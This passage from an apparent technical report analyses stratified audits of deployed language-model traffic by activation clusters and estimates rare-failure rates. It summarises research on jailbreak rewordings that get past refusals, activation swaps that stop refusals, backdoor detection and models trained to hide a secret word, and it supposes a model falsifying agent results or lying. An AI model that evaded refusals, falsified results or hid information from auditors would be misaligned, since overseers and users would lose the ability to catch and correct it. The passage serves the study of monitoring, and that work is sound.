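Stratified sampling could improve these odds by directing more audits to the clusters that contain the failure. In the earlier example, stratum A holds 90% of traffic, B 9% and C 1%. Suppose that a new failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000 and that all of its cases lie in one stratum. The failure rate in that stratum is the overall rate divided by W, the stratum's share of traffic, which gives 1 in 90,000 for A and 1 in 1,000 for C. The next table shows the chance that 10,000 audits include at least one case.

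| Design | Audits in A, B and C | Failure in A | Failure in B | Failure in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 9,000, 900 and 100 on average | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Neyman | 6,795, 2,148 and 1,057 | 7.3% | 21% | 65% |
| Half uniform, half equal | 6,167, 2,117 and 1,717 | 6.6% | 21% | 82% |
| Equal | 3,333 in each | 3.6% | 31% | 96% |

The Neyman split here is calculated from the rates of a failure the developer already knows about. A developer who uses it to look for a new failure is assuming that the new failure occurs in the same clusters.

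An equal split multiplies the chance of detection by ten if the failure is in C, but cuts it by more than half if the failure is in A. Suppose the developer knows that the failure is in one of the two, and let q be the probability that it is in C. The equal split has the better chance when

q × 96.4% + (1 − q) × 3.6% > 9.5%,

which requires q to be above about 6%. C holds only about 1% of the traffic in A and C combined, so the developer needs a reason to think that C is nearly six times as likely to contain the failure as its size suggests. For the Neyman split and the half-and-half split, the break-even point is just under 4%.

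The break-even point also depends on how rare the failure is. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, uniform sampling has a 63% chance of catching it, and the equal split is better only if q exceeds 47%. For one that occurs once in ten million, q only has to exceed about 2%. Uneven auditing is therefore easier to justify for very rare failures, but the chance of catching one is low with either method. The equal split has a 3.3% chance of catching the one-in-ten-million failure even if every case is in C.

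If the clusters carry no information about where failures are, the chance that a stratum contains the new failure equals its share of traffic. Averaged over the three strata, the chance of detection is then 9.5% for uniform sampling, 9.1% for Neyman, 8.7% for half and half, and 7.0% for the equal split. Uniform sampling does best because each extra audit in a stratum adds less to the chance of detection than the one before. Going from 100 audits in C to 3,333 is 33 times as many but makes detection there only ten times as likely, and it leaves fewer audits for the other strata. The same reasoning applies to any number of strata, so the scheme helps to find a new failure only if the clusters carry information about where it is. If the failure is spread evenly over all traffic, every split gives the same 9.5%.

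Uneven auditing also weakens the guarantee from a clean audit. If nₕ audits in stratum h find nothing, the failure could still occur there at a rate of about 3/nₕ, which amounts to 3Wₕ/nₕ of all traffic. The bound on overall prevalence is the largest of these values across strata. It is 30 per 100,000 under proportional allocation, 40 under Neyman, 44 under half and half, and 81 under the equal split. Proportional allocation gives the lowest bound because any other split leaves some stratum with less than its proportional share of audits.

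### Rare groups that k-means absorbs

A failure confined to a small group of similar conversations should be the easiest kind for this scheme to find. An audit can still miss it if k-means puts the group in a larger cluster, if the group has its own cluster but the audit samples too few conversations from it, or if the failing conversations are never logged.

When k-means splits N points into groups of N₁ and N₂ whose centers are a distance d apart, the total squared distance from the points to their centers falls by N₁N₂d²/N. For a fixed distance, this reduction is largest when the two groups are equal in size, so a small group must lie farther from the other points to get its own cluster. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* derives the uniform effect, the tendency of k-means to produce clusters of similar size, from the product N₁N₂d².

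Suppose k-means is splitting 10,000 conversations into two clusters, and 100 of them are failures in a tight group at a distance D from the center of the other 9,900. K-means minimizes the total squared distance from conversations to their cluster centers. Giving the failures their own cluster lowers that total by 99D². The alternative is to cut the 9,900 ordinary conversations in half. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ along their widest direction, the centers of the two halves are about 1.6σ apart, and the cut lowers the total by about 6,300σ². Separating the failures therefore lowers the total more only if D is greater than about 8σ. A group at 5σ would look clearly separate on a scatter plot, but k-means would leave it in one of the two halves. For ten failures instead of 100, D would have to be greater than about 25σ.

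More clusters make absorption less likely. If two million conversations form 500 ordinary clusters of 4,000, a group of 20 failures needs to be about 11σ away to get its own center, where σ is now the spread within one cluster. For a group 5σ away to get its own center, the ordinary clusters would have to shrink to about 800 conversations each, which means about 2,500 clusters if the spread stayed the same. A developer with 3,000 audits could then check one conversation in each cluster and have about 500 audits left. One check would find this failure if its cluster contained nothing else, whereas 3,000 audits chosen uniformly at random would have a 3% chance of finding it.

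*Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) demonstrates this approach on a small two-dimensional dataset with one large group and two small ones. K-means with three clusters fails to recover the groups, but with six it isolates both small groups and divides the large one into four. The method then merges neighboring clusters that probably belong together and keeps isolated clusters separate. The paper cites an earlier suggestion to use one cluster for every four data points. For two million conversations, that would be 500,000 clusters, far more than any audit could cover, so the merging step would have to reduce the number greatly.

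Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, found that the coefficient of variation of k-means cluster sizes (their standard deviation divided by their mean) tends to fall between about 0.3 and 1.0. For strata A, B and C it is about 1.2, so the sizes in the example are slightly more uneven than k-means usually produces. A set of hundreds of clusters can still fall within the usual range and include a few very small ones.

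AcTracer requires clusters to be equal in size. If each cluster has to hold 4,000 conversations, a group of 20 failures makes up at most 0.5% of its cluster, even if its activations are far from all the others. An auditor would need to check about 560 conversations in that cluster for a 95% chance of finding a failure, compared with one if the 20 failures had their own cluster. The size rule might also split the group across several clusters, depending on which ones have room.

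Absorption alone does not make an audit worse than uniform sampling. If the developer audits six conversations from each of 500 equally sized clusters, the chance of finding one of the 20 failures is 3%, the same as for 3,000 conversations sampled uniformly.

Even when k-means starts with a center on a rare group, the fast version in the FAISS library may later remove that center. Weiss generated 20 large groups of 2,000 points and three distant groups of 80, and asked for 23 clusters. The starting procedure put a center on each distant group in all ten runs. After five passes through the data, the library's size rule had removed all three centers in every run, while Weiss's distance test kept them all. The rule's cutoff is a tenth of the average cluster size, so with two million conversations and 500 clusters, it could remove the center of any group smaller than about 400. The rule applies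 until training ends, so it also removes a center that moves back to the group.

The distance test spares a small cluster if the squared distance to the nearest other center is more than four times the average squared error. On Covertype, a forest-cover dataset where a few rare soil types form isolated groups, k-means ended with 58% more error than the standard algorithm when it used the size rule, and 24% less when it didn't. But on three datasets of embeddings, the distance test never spared a cluster, because every small cluster lay close to another one. Activations resemble those embeddings more than tables of soil types, so the distance test may not help much if failing conversations lie near ordinary ones.

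Other versions of k-means change the objective. One approach gives more weight to points in small clusters, but *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* notes that this also amplifies outliers. Another builds many small clusters and merges them, which usually takes time proportional to the square of the number of points, or four trillion steps for two million conversations. In the paper's own method, the points around each center push other centers away, so the centers do not crowd into the largest group. In an experiment on an unbalanced set of handwritten digits, it improved clustering accuracy by 35% over ordinary k-means when each was combined with a neural network. The paper gives a running time for its method that grows with the square of the number of clusters, while that of k-means grows linearly, and this difference would matter with 500 clusters or more.

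*Density-based clustering* doesn't need a preset number of clusters. The user chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbors, and the algorithm joins points in crowded regions into clusters of any size or shape. Points in sparse regions stay outside every cluster as "noise". A tight group of 20 points can form its own cluster next to one of 200,000 if the minimum is below 20. However, if the radius is too large, the rare group merges with its neighbors, and if it is too small, much of the ordinary traffic becomes noise. A good radius is hard to find in spaces with thousands of dimensions because distances between points tend to be similar. The developer also has to audit the noise as its own stratum, or the estimate will omit that traffic.

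An *outlier stratum* is simpler to add. The developer takes the 1% of conversations farthest from their cluster centers and gives them a fixed share of the audits. Suppose this stratum gets 1,000 of 10,000 audits and the other 9,000 are spread proportionally over the remaining traffic. If a failure with a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 lies entirely among the outliers, the chance of seeing it is 63%. If it lies elsewhere, the chance is 8.7%, compared with 9.5% under uniform sampling. The stratum therefore raises the overall chance of detection if the failure has more than about a 1.5% chance of being among the outliers. The prevalence estimate loses little precision, since the variance from the remaining traffic rises by about 10%. However, many of the 1,000 audits will go to conversations that are unusual for harmless reasons, such as rare languages or garbled text. The stratum would also miss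 a tight group of failures with its own cluster center, because its members lie close to that center.

### Rare groups that get too few audits

Auditing a minimum number of conversations in every cluster reliably catches failures in a small cluster only if a large share of its conversations fail. Two checks have a 95% chance of finding a failure only if at least 78% of the cluster's conversations are failures. Spreading 3,000 audits evenly over 500 clusters allows six checks per cluster, which lowers the required share to 39%. If 20 of a cluster's 200 conversations are failures, six checks would miss all of them more than half the time.

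A *uniform reserve* is the part of the audit budget used to sample uniformly from all traffic, regardless of cluster. In the three-stratum example, moving half of the audits from an equal split into a reserve lowers the chance of detection in C from 96% to 82% and raises it in A from 3.6% to 6.6%. Even if the clustering is useless, the reserve's 5,000 audits alone give a 4.9% chance of finding a one-in-100,000 failure anywhere in the traffic. The reserve also lets the developer check whether the heavily audited clusters have more failures. When the clustering is good, however, the reserve lowers the chance of finding failures in small clusters.

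Once the audit finds a case, the developer can check the conversations near it. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) shows how to do this without biasing the estimate. The surveyor starts with a random sample. Whenever a sampled unit meets a condition, such as containing a rare bird, the surveyor also checks its neighbors, then the neighbors of any neighbor that meets the condition, until no new cases turn up. In one example, an initial sample of ten squares on a 400-square map grows to 45. *Adaptive cluster sampling design with primary and secondary units* (Thompson, 1989) recommends such designs when a population's clumps are hard to locate in advance, because stratification alone is then insufficient.

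A simple average over everything checked would be too high, because the surveyor seeks out cases. One of Thompson's unbiased estimators instead treats each connected group of cases, or *network*, as a unit and divides the group's total by the probability that the initial sample includes at least one of its cases. If the initial sample contains n₁ of N conversations, that probability is about 1 − (1 − n₁/N)^m for a network of m cases. Harmless neighbors count only if they were in the initial sample.

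For an audit, two conversations could count as neighbors if they are within a fixed distance of each other in activation space. Defining a conversation's neighbors as the ten nearest to it would not work directly, because Thompson's method requires the relation to be mutual, and conversation A can be among B's ten nearest without B being among A's.

Suppose 20 failures among two million conversations form one network, and the developer starts with 10,000 uniform audits. The chance of finding at least one of the failures is still 9.5%, because the developer follows neighbors only after finding a failure. If the developer finds one, following its neighbors leads to all 20, and the estimated total is 20 divided by 0.095, or about 210 failures. Without following neighbors, a single failure in the same sample would give an estimate of 200. The extra checks hardly change the estimate, but they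 give the developer 20 examples to use in studying the failure and writing a grader for it.

Thompson's results show the same limitation for yes-or-no outcomes. On a map that recorded how many objects each square contained, with two tight groups and only nine occupied squares, the adaptive design was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as simple random sampling. On a different map that recorded only whether each square was occupied, the adaptive design with an initial sample of two squares had 1.9 times the variance of a simple random sample with the same expected total size. Two squares are 0.5% of the map, the same fraction as 10,000 of two million conversations. The adaptive design matched simple random sampling only when the initial sample reached 50 squares, an eighth of the map.

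Adaptive sampling also makes the number of checks in an audit hard to predict. Brown, Salehi and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive and unequal probability survey designs for environmental management*, point out that field workers don't know the final sample size in advance and must visit many edge units that never enter the estimate. They describe a simpler design that surveys an entire stratum as soon as one case is found there. In a survey of rare buttercups with 12 strata of 25 plots, workers first checked three plots per stratum and found the plant in three strata, which brought the full survey to 102 plots. With conversation clusters of 4,000, a single hit would require more checks than the whole budget of 3,000. Brown and colleagues note that these designs work better when the strata are closer in size to the natural clumps, which is another reason to use many small clusters.

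### Estimating what the audit has not seen

The failures an audit finds give some information about the ones it missed. If most types of failure in a sample appear only once, there are probably more types that did not appear at all. Under the *Good–Turing estimate*, the total probability of all types absent from a sample is about equal to the fraction of the sample made up of types that appear exactly once.

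Suppose an audit of 10,000 uniformly sampled conversations finds six failures. Three are of the same type, and the other three are each the only one of its type. Harmless conversations count as one very common type, so only three of the 10,000 conversations belong to types seen once. The estimated share of traffic with unseen types of failure is therefore 3 in 10,000, or about 600 of the two million conversations. This estimate covers all unseen types together, whereas OpenAI's threshold applies to each type separately.

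McAllester and Schapire prove in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that the estimate's bias is at most 1/n for n audits, but their confidence bound is much too loose for rare failures. At 95% confidence, it adds about 9 percentage points to the estimate for 10,000 audits. Even for 700,000 audits it adds about 1.1 points, which is nearly 400 times OpenAI's threshold. The estimate is also very noisy with three singletons (types found exactly once), and it drops to zero if the audit finds none.

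The estimate assumes independent draws from the same traffic, so it suits a uniform reserve better than a sample that favors certain clusters. It also depends on how finely the developer divides failures into types. If two of the three singletons are "invented a search result" and "invented a calculator result", merging them creates one type seen twice, which leaves one singleton and reduces the estimate by two thirds. The estimate also leaves out failures that the auditor does not recognize, because the auditor counts those conversations as harmless.

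### Failures outside the logs

Auditors cannot find a failure in conversations the developer does not have, however they allocate their audits. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let their data be used to improve models. They left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise business accounts, traffic from other companies' software through OpenAI's API, and the coding agent Codex. They also excluded conversations with file attachments because of technical limits. Their sample of GPT-5.4 traffic ran from 7 to 21 days after release, so it could not include a behavior that began in the fourth week.

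Suppose the logs cover 60% of all traffic and 10,000 uniform audits of the logs find no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate in the logged traffic but no bound on the rest. If the failure occurs in 1% of the unlogged conversations, its overall prevalence is about 0.4%, roughly 13 times the bound that the developer might have reported for the whole service. Agents and business software may well fail in ways that ordinary chats do not, so assuming that the unlogged traffic resembles the logs is risky.

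Replaying old conversations through an unreleased model can also miss failures that involve a new tool, because past users had no reason to write requests that would bring them out. Williams and colleagues note that even a sample skewed toward likely failures would not be enough if old conversations do not elicit the new behavior. To cover such cases, the developer has to write new test prompts or audit the first days of real use separately.

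## Experiments on what activation clusters separate

Activation clusters can be useful strata even if the model follows the same internal procedure in all of them. For example, a model might make more mistakes on tax questions than on recipes because tax is harder. But text clusters could separate tax from recipes too, so the case for using activations instead depends on whether they also reflect differences in processing that the text does not show.

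### What would show a difference in computation

Different activations do not by themselves show different computation. A pocket calculator follows the same steps to add 2 and 3 as to add 40 and 50, although it holds different numbers. A model may also reach the same answer through different computations. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) points out that an internal state can give the right answer to the current question for incompatible reasons.

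Researchers usually test for a difference between two clusters by intervening on the model. They can make the same change to the activations in both clusters and check whether it has the intended effect in only one. They can disable parts of the network to learn which parts the model relies on for each cluster. Or they can write out possible algorithms and check which one predicts the effect of changing the model's intermediate results.

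A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that can reproduce a behavior when the rest of the network is disabled. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, such as naming the item in a given box. They found a circuit for each variant, then tested it on other variants of the same task. Of the 136 pairs they compared across three models, both circuits worked on each other's variant in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on first-item questions, where 1 means it matches the full model, but only 0.27 on eighth-item questions. Prompts with the same task and nearly the same words can therefore depend on different parts of a network.

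Finding one circuit that covers two clusters is much weaker evidence that the model processes them alike. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with box questions, a single circuit scored 0.92 on the arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as well as separate circuits did. But the separate arithmetic circuit scored below zero on the boxes. Of the joint circuit's connections, 98% also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits, so it had combined parts of both.

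The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for different inputs to the same task mostly reused the same components, with a median reuse of 89%, but few of the same neurons, with a median of 4%. The circuits that two standard methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A developer comparing two activation clusters would need to use one method throughout, and compare random halves of a single cluster to see how much difference arises by chance.

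### What the clusters contain

A 2026 experiment clustered layer 20 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Each token was a separate point, for nearly 25 million in all. K-means grouped these into 64 clusters, and repeated two-way splits divided those into 2,048.

Many of the first 64 clusters corresponded to parts of speech or to subjects such as place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. Further splits divided a cluster of nouns into physical things and social or abstract ones. The word "in" appeared in several clusters, including one for medical contexts and one for the start of a sentence. Other splits had no clear meaning, and one put "is", "was" and "are" in both of the resulting clusters.

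To measure how coherent the clusters were, the experimenter showed a language model two sets of 20 snippets, one from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters. The model identified the single-cluster set about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the snippets came from the points nearest each cluster's center, which were about the closest 0.01% of members when there were 64 clusters. The test shows that clusters are coherent near their centers, but an auditor samples from the whole cluster, including its edges.

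The experimenter also replaced the activation of a prompt's last token with one pointing toward a cluster's center. The model then continued as if the last token had belonged to that cluster. For example, after code ending in "import java", it named a package beginning with "org". Position in activation space therefore affects what the model writes. But the model could still be applying the same steps to activations in different clusters, as in the calculator example, where different numbers go through the same steps.

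Clusters may separate different things in different models. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of two models into as many as 32,000 regions, each described by a center and ten directions in which its activations vary. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, regions increasingly formed around particular words as the number of regions grew, but in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, most regions covered broad themes even at 32,000.

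Shafran and colleagues also tested how much information is lost by keeping only the regions' centers. They looked for parts of Gemma's activations that they could change to alter its answers predictably. For facts such as an entity's continent, country or language, the centers alone worked as well as the full description. For multiple-choice questions, they looked for the part that encodes the correct option's position in the list, and accuracy was 80% with the full description but only 39% with the centers alone. Much of the information about this intermediate step in answering the question therefore lay in differences within regions, which an auditor who keeps only the cluster labels would discard.

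Clusters can also fail to match the roles that sentences play in a model's reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) sorted sentences from the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, into 12 clusters and compared the clusters with separate labels for each sentence's role. The normalized mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.131. Some clusters seemed to be associated with the model revising a decision, but not specifically with it noticing or correcting an error.

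A common objection to clustering is that it may mix several concepts in one cluster or split one concept among several. Shafran and colleagues found many splits. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbors, and 20% shared a theme with all three. A split may be accurate, since a model may represent in two ways what people regard as one concept, but it makes an auditor's work harder. Suppose 200 failures are in one cluster of 4,000 conversations. An auditor who has found one of them can expect to find about five more by checking another 100 conversations in that cluster. If the same 200 failures are spread evenly over 50 clusters of that size, the auditor can expect to find fewer than 0.1 more on average by checking another 100 in the same cluster. Searching neighboring clusters as well would help if the pieces lie close together.

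### Harmful requests and refusals

Requests for harmful content provide a more direct test, because researchers can compare the clusters with what the model does next. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) grouped such requests with a method that processes activations one at a time. If an activation is within a set distance of an existing example, it joins the nearest example's region. Otherwise, it becomes the example for a new region. Because the user chooses the distance instead of the number of regions, even a small group gets its own region if it is far enough from the others, whereas k-means might merge it into a larger cluster.

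Rumbelow applied the method to the last-token activations of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 benign requests. The method formed regions without using labels marking which requests were harmful. In the instruction-tuned models, 99% of the harmful requests for Gemma-2-2B and 100% for Llama-3.1-8B fell in regions with no benign requests at the best layer. In the base models, the share never exceeded 23% for Gemma and 53% for Llama.

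However, the regions did not separate the harmful requests that the models answered from those they refused. Wholly harmful regions contained 32 of the 34 harmful requests that Gemma answered and 75 of the 78 that Llama answered. Rumbelow concludes that the models had represented the requests as harmful and that the failure came at a later step.

These regions would still make useful strata, because an auditor looking for this failure could skip most benign requests. Among harmful requests, the regions narrow the search only a little. Gemma refused every request in 23 of its 37 harmful regions, and Llama did so in 52 of its 91. If failures had fallen at random among regions of equal size, about 15 of Gemma's regions and 39 of Llama's would have had none. Uneven region sizes could account for part of the difference.

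Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied harmful requests reworded to get past a model's refusals. They subtracted the activations for the plain version of each request from those for the reworded version, then plotted the differences. Rewordings of the same type formed clear groups, and types with similar meanings tended to lie near one another. They warned that these groupings did not prove that the types worked through separate processes.

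They then averaged the differences for each type to obtain a correction vector, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it processed reworded requests that had previously succeeded. The published version (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) reports results for four models that were easy to mislead. The correction reduced the average success rate of these requests from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and the type that supplied the vector. With random vectors of the same length, the rate fell only to between 57% and 71%. A vector from one type usually worked on the others, even when the two types had little wording in common.

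This counts against treating each cluster as a separate mechanism. If the clusters were separate mechanisms, a correction derived from one should do little in the others. A developer who finds ten clusters of successful rewordings might therefore have found only one weakness.

Different rewordings could affect the model in different ways at first but all end up weakening its signal that the request is harmful. Restoring that signal would then counteract every type of rewording, so the result does not show that the whole computation is the same. Ball and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the direction associated with harmfulness from their vectors. In Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, the rewordings' average success rate after correction rose from 2% to 48%, so much of the effect had come through that direction. In MPT 7B, another open model, it rose only from 5% to 7%. They conclude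 that a weaker signal of harm is a central mechanism but not the only one. Subtracting the vectors also lowered one model's accuracy on a general knowledge test by as much as 16 percentage points.

Jailbreak types that share a mechanism can still differ in how often they succeed. Before any correction, success rates on Vicuna 13B ranged from 26% to 97% across the types selected for the main tests, so auditing such types at different rates could make an estimate more precise. But Ball and colleagues found the groups after subtracting the activations for the plain version of each request, which removes much of the request's subject matter. Real traffic rarely includes a plain version, so clusters of raw activations may group conversations by subject instead.

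### Grouping by gradients, circuits and causal models

Some methods group inputs by evidence of how the model processes them. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) uses *gradients*. A prediction's gradient lists how much the model's error would change for a slight change in each parameter. If two predictions rely on different parts of the network, their gradients may have little overlap. The paper groups predictions with similar gradients into 400 clusters to look for "quanta", the separate skills that it proposes make up a model's abilities. It assumes that each prediction uses only one skill, which it acknowledges is probably unrealistic. Gradients also take much more storage than activations. In a model with eight billion parameters, the gradient for each prediction contains eight billion numbers, while an activation at one layer contains a few thousand.

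Rai and colleagues cluster prompts by how much each connection in the network contributes to the answer. For each prompt, they mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total contribution. They compress each of these patterns to 20 numbers and run k-means. In mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained only one task. Within tasks, the clusters also separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant. In four of those seven pairs, different clusters' circuits covered different variants, as expected.

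For the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than splitting the prompts at random, so the method worked best where the differences were already clearest. The method also compares the correct answer with a specific wrong one, which is easy to define for "10 + 50 =" but not for a long conversation about a user's job.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also found several families of circuits within one sentence-completion task. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the families differed mainly by the order in which two names appeared. The families tended to become clearer as the researchers described the circuits in finer detail, moving from components to the connections between them.

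Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, sorted inputs by which algorithm best described a model's internal steps. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers. One possible algorithm adds the first two numbers and then the third. To test it on 2 + 3 + 4, they could take the part of the model's state that should hold the first sum and replace it with the same part from 7 + 1 + 5. If the model follows this algorithm, it should answer 12, which is 8 + 4.

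At the middle layers, no informative algorithm fitted every input. Pîslar and colleagues therefore assigned each algorithm the largest set of inputs they could find on which it met a chosen level of accuracy. In one comparison on a second task, with 64 logic problems, no single algorithm perfectly explained more than half of the inputs, while a combination explained 75%. When they required only 80% accuracy, each algorithm covered all the inputs by itself. The apparent number of mechanisms thus depended on the accuracy they required. Part of the improvement may also come from selecting the inputs on which each algorithm scores well. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) had earlier looked for the largest group of inputs in which a single causal model held for every pair.

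These methods need a candidate algorithm or a well-defined answer, so they suit small experiments better than millions of conversations. A developer could still use them to check a few activation clusters. For example, the developer could build a narrow task from the prompts in two clusters and test whether a circuit found in one cluster also works in the other.

### Tests with a planted difference

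Researchers can also plant a known difference in a model and see whether clustering finds it. In a *backdoor* attack, someone tampers with the training data so that a hidden pattern makes the model give a chosen label. The model may then label both an ordinary picture of a cat and a tampered picture of a dog "cat", but for different reasons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses this difference to find the tampered examples. The method takes all the examples with one label, compresses their activations from the last hidden layer, and splits them into two clusters with k-means. In experiments on images and film reviews, legitimate and tampered examples separated visibly. This is direct evidence that activations can distinguish inputs that get the same output for different reasons.

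*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that tampered and clean examples do not separate well when the planted pattern is subtle. K-means also splits clean data in two, so the user needs another way to decide whether a split means anything. One option is the silhouette score, which compares how far apart two clusters are with how spread out each one is. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied it to image classifiers in which certain patterns acted as backdoors although nobody had planted them. The scores for clean sets of images overlapped with those for sets containing the patterns, and many clean sets scored among the highest.

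Rumbelow tested 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow recorded activations at two formatting tokens before each reply, where the word could not appear, and listed the regions of activation space that each retrained model reached but the original did not. In 19 of the 21, at least one of these regions was closely associated with the secret word or related words.

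Rumbelow did not need the secret to make the list, but used it to choose the best region. A simple rule limited to the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the retrained model found the word in 13 models. A developer could make the same comparison between a new model and its predecessor by running both on the same conversations. The test was easier than an audit for rare failures because each model had its secret to keep in all 500 transcripts.

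### Choosing what to cluster

Whether activations form separate clusters can depend on the layer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) inserted a concept into a model's activations at one of ten positions in a prompt, then examined the final token. The results for the ten positions largely overlapped at lower layers but formed ten separate clusters at layer 24 in one model, layer 17 in another and layer 29 in a third. Each plotted point was an average over 30 runs, which removes much of the variation between prompts, so single conversations would probably form less distinct clusters.

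In one of Rumbelow's models, the secret word "gold" was among the three words most closely associated with a region at layers 16, 28, 32 and 36, but thousands of places down the list at layers 20, 24 and 40. A middle layer like the one AcTracer uses for benchmark questions may therefore be a poor choice for finding some failures.

The layer where clusters separate best may also differ from the layer where changing the activations most affects the model's behavior. Rumbelow swapped the part of the activations associated with harmful regions for its counterpart from benign regions. At layer 14, this stopped Gemma from refusing 28 of 32 harmful requests and Llama from refusing 29 of 32. At the layers where harmful and benign requests separated best, it worked on only seven requests in Gemma (layer 18) and five in Llama (layer 17).

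Auditors also have to reduce a conversation to a single point. Averaging activations over the whole conversation captures events that happen after the last token of the prompt, but it dilutes them. Suppose the model falsifies a result in 20 tokens of a 10,000-token agent run. If this moves those tokens' activations by a distance D in the same direction, the average for the run moves by only D/500. Averaging over each sentence dilutes events less, but a long run then has hundreds of points, and the developer must decide how to use them to assign the run to one stratum.

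A possible compromise is to record what share of a text's tokens falls in each region. Rumbelow trained simple classifiers on these shares to predict attributes such as sentiment and news topic. They reached 90.5% of the accuracy of classifiers trained on averaged activations when using 20,295 regions, and 82% when using 203.

Most of these experiments compress activations before clustering, which can discard the difference that an auditor wants to find. In the gpt-oss-20b experiment, compressing activations from 2,880 numbers to 100 lost 22% of the variance. The clustering method also mattered. A density-based method produced more distinct clusters from the same sentences but left 77% of the sentences outside every cluster, so most would fall in one leftover stratum.

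The number of clusters determines which differences show up. Rumbelow demonstrated this with short prompts that ended in one color and mentioned another in parentheses. Three regions divided the prompts perfectly by the final color. Seven divided them almost perfectly by the pair of colors, revealing the weaker influence of the color in parentheses. With 29, the regions broke up the pairs and matched them poorly.

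If dishonesty affects the activations only weakly, separating it could require many clusters. Suppose conversations cover 100 subjects in ten languages, and both subject and language affect the activations more than whether the model is lying. The clusters would have to separate 1,000 combinations of subject and language before dividing each into honest and dishonest conversations. With the resulting 2,000 clusters, 3,000 audits would average only 1.5 per cluster.

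Clusters can also change when the developer repeats the procedure on the same data. Rumbelow built regions five times at each of three resolutions, changing only the order of the data, then matched regions between runs and compared their centers by cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two centers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. A score based on a region's size and tightness predicted which regions would recur. The fifth of regions with the highest scores had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83, and the lowest fifth averaged 0.59 to 0.62. Size was a much better predictor than tightness, so small regions were generally the least stable.

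This instability is inconvenient for an auditor of rare failures, who may care most about the small regions. Unstable clusters do not bias a prevalence estimate if the developer finalizes them before labeling, but they make it hard to tell whether cluster 212, for example, got worse between March and April. For such comparisons, the developer can keep the old cluster centers and assign new conversations to them, as long as the model has not changed.

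### Sparse autoencoders and text as alternatives

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. One activation can have features for its subject, language and tone at the same time, whereas a cluster gives it a single label. Features could help with a failure that only weakly affects the activations, because a feature can be active without being the strongest influence. Strata cannot overlap as features do, so a developer would have to turn the features into separate groups, perhaps by dividing conversations by how strongly one suspicious feature is active.

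On several tests, clusters matched or beat autoencoder features. In the Qwen experiment, the judge identified real clusters 97% of the time and real features 79%. The test gave clusters an advantage, because the 20 examples shown for a feature were about half of all those available. Shafran and colleagues estimated that people could interpret 96% of their description of an activation in context, weighting each part by its size, compared with 29% for autoencoders.

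Rumbelow used a benchmark for detecting whether a text contains a given concept. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. Choosing the best region for each of 500 concepts gave a score of 0.937, and choosing the best autoencoder feature gave 0.911. Even at the resolution where the regions and features agreed most, only about one region in five had a close counterpart among the features.

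In the same benchmark, a classifier trained on labeled examples to use only the words in each text scored 0.931, almost the same as the best regions, so counting words is nearly enough when the vocabulary reveals the concept.

Word counts did much worse than activations at separating harmful requests from benign ones. Rumbelow clustered the requests by their words and word pairs, weighting rare ones more heavily, and made as many clusters as there were regions in Llama's best layer. Only 27% of harmful requests fell in clusters with no benign requests, compared with 99% to 100% for activations. But word counts cannot match differently worded requests for the same thing, which the text embeddings in Tamkin and colleagues' system are designed to do. A fairer test would cluster the same conversations by text embeddings and by activations, then compare how unevenly real failures fall across each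 set of clusters.

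## Benchmark trials of sampling by hidden-state cluster

No published trial seems to have compared activation clusters with text clusters as strata for finding unsafe behavior. The nearest evidence comes from benchmarks, where researchers know the model's score on every question and can measure the error of an estimate based on a few labels. Most of these trials estimate accuracy for models that often get questions wrong, so their results may not carry over to a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

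### How AcTracer chooses questions to label

Huang and colleagues built AcTracer, the source of the six-step pipeline, on the idea that questions a model handles similarly will get similar scores. They chose a middle layer because earlier studies found these layers most informative about properties such as truthfulness and knowledge. To set the number of clusters, AcTracer tries many values and looks for the elbow, the point beyond which adding clusters reduces the distances only slowly.

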